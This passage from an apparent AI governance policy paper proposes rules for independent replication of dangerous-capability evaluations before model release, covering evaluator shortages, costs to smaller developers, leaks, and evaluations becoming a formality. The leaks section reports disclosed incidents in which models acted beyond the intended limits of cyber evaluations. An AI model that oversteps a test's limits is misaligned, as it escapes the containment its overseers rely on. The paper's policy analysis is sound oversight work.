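| Deadline | 20 business days with the final model; no release without a result | 14 days for the re-run; if it is late, the block stays if the developer caused the delay and lapses if the institute did |
| Conflict | No release until further tests bring the probability of danger below 1% | The block lapses if the re-run finds nothing and was strong enough to detect the danger |
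| Payer | The developer, through the common fund | The common fund |
| Published | Verdict, model version, faults the two tests could share, reasons for any redaction | Verdict at once; technical details after a fix |

The release version doesn't prohibit releasing a model that fails. A developer that relies on safeguards would need a second clause stating that the safeguards prevent access to the ability and requiring two evaluations of that claim.

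A developer that publishes its weights couldn't use the second clause, and would need clean results on the ability itself before publication.

### Too few evaluators

The release clause would require roughly 90 independent replications a year if five developers each released six models a year and each release depended on three claims. At four weeks each, the replications would keep about eight qualified teams busy all year, and finding that many would be hard but possible. If every replication had to be a laboratory trial like Active Site's, which took four people more than a year, the developers would need over 90 teams and about $170 million a year.

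The clause should therefore accept expert red-teaming or agent tasks for most releases and require laboratory trials only on a regular schedule. The fund could also pay to train new evaluators. Brundage and colleagues suggest accreditation with different levels and specialities, and consortia that teams could join when they lack some of the expertise. The EU's exception for developers that can't find an evaluator is reasonable while there are so few evaluators, but it gives developers little reason to help create more. A better exception would expire after a year or two, or would let the developer release the model only to vetted users.

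### The cost to smaller developers

A $500,000 replication would cost 5% of annual revenue for a company with $10 million in sales, but only 0.005% for one with $10 billion. Charging developers in proportion to their revenue would remove most of the smaller company's disadvantage.

Exempting small companies altogether would be riskier. SB 53 applies its strictest duties only to developers with revenue above $500 million, but a small company can train a strong model and publish the weights. The exemption should instead depend on the model, as in the EU code. A model clearly weaker than those that have already passed may need only a check of the developer's own test.

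### Leaks and accidents

Charnock and colleagues warn that an outside evaluator could misuse a version of the model that lacks safeguards, work out confidential details of its design from its output probabilities, or carry knowledge from one developer to another. They think developers can limit these risks with methods from other industries, such as temporary accounts, access only to what each evaluator needs, and secure rooms for reading documents.

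Accidents are harder to prevent. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that models had acted beyond the intended limits of the test during cyber evaluations by two outside testers. If each test had a 1% chance of such an incident, 90 tests a year would have a 60% chance of at least one. Keeping tests inside the company doesn't avoid the problem, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have all disclosed similar incidents of their own. The clause should count a cyber evaluation only if the evaluator's test environment has passed a security check, even if this leaves fewer evaluators.

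### When the count becomes a formality

A developer could meet the requirement for two evaluations with one good test and one poor one. In the running example, one clean result leaves a 2.4% probability that the model is dangerous. Suppose the second evaluator's test misses 80% of dangerous models and raises a false alarm for 10% of harmless ones. A second clean result would lower the probability only to 2.1%, which is still twice the bar for release.

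Anthropic once required comprehensive assessments at least every three months, but extended the interval to six months in 2024 because teams were prioritizing frequent evaluations over thorough testing and better methods. A developer that has to produce a certain number of evaluations may likewise choose the quickest ones.

Brundage and colleagues worry that auditing could become "a checkbox exercise" and propose a body that audits the auditors and can revoke their accreditation. The clause can help by counting only tests with a known detection rate. Before an evaluation counts towards a release, the evaluator would have to show that its test catches most of the known dangerous models the developer supplies as controls. An evaluator that failed this check could still publish its result, but the developer couldn't count it as one of the two required evaluations.
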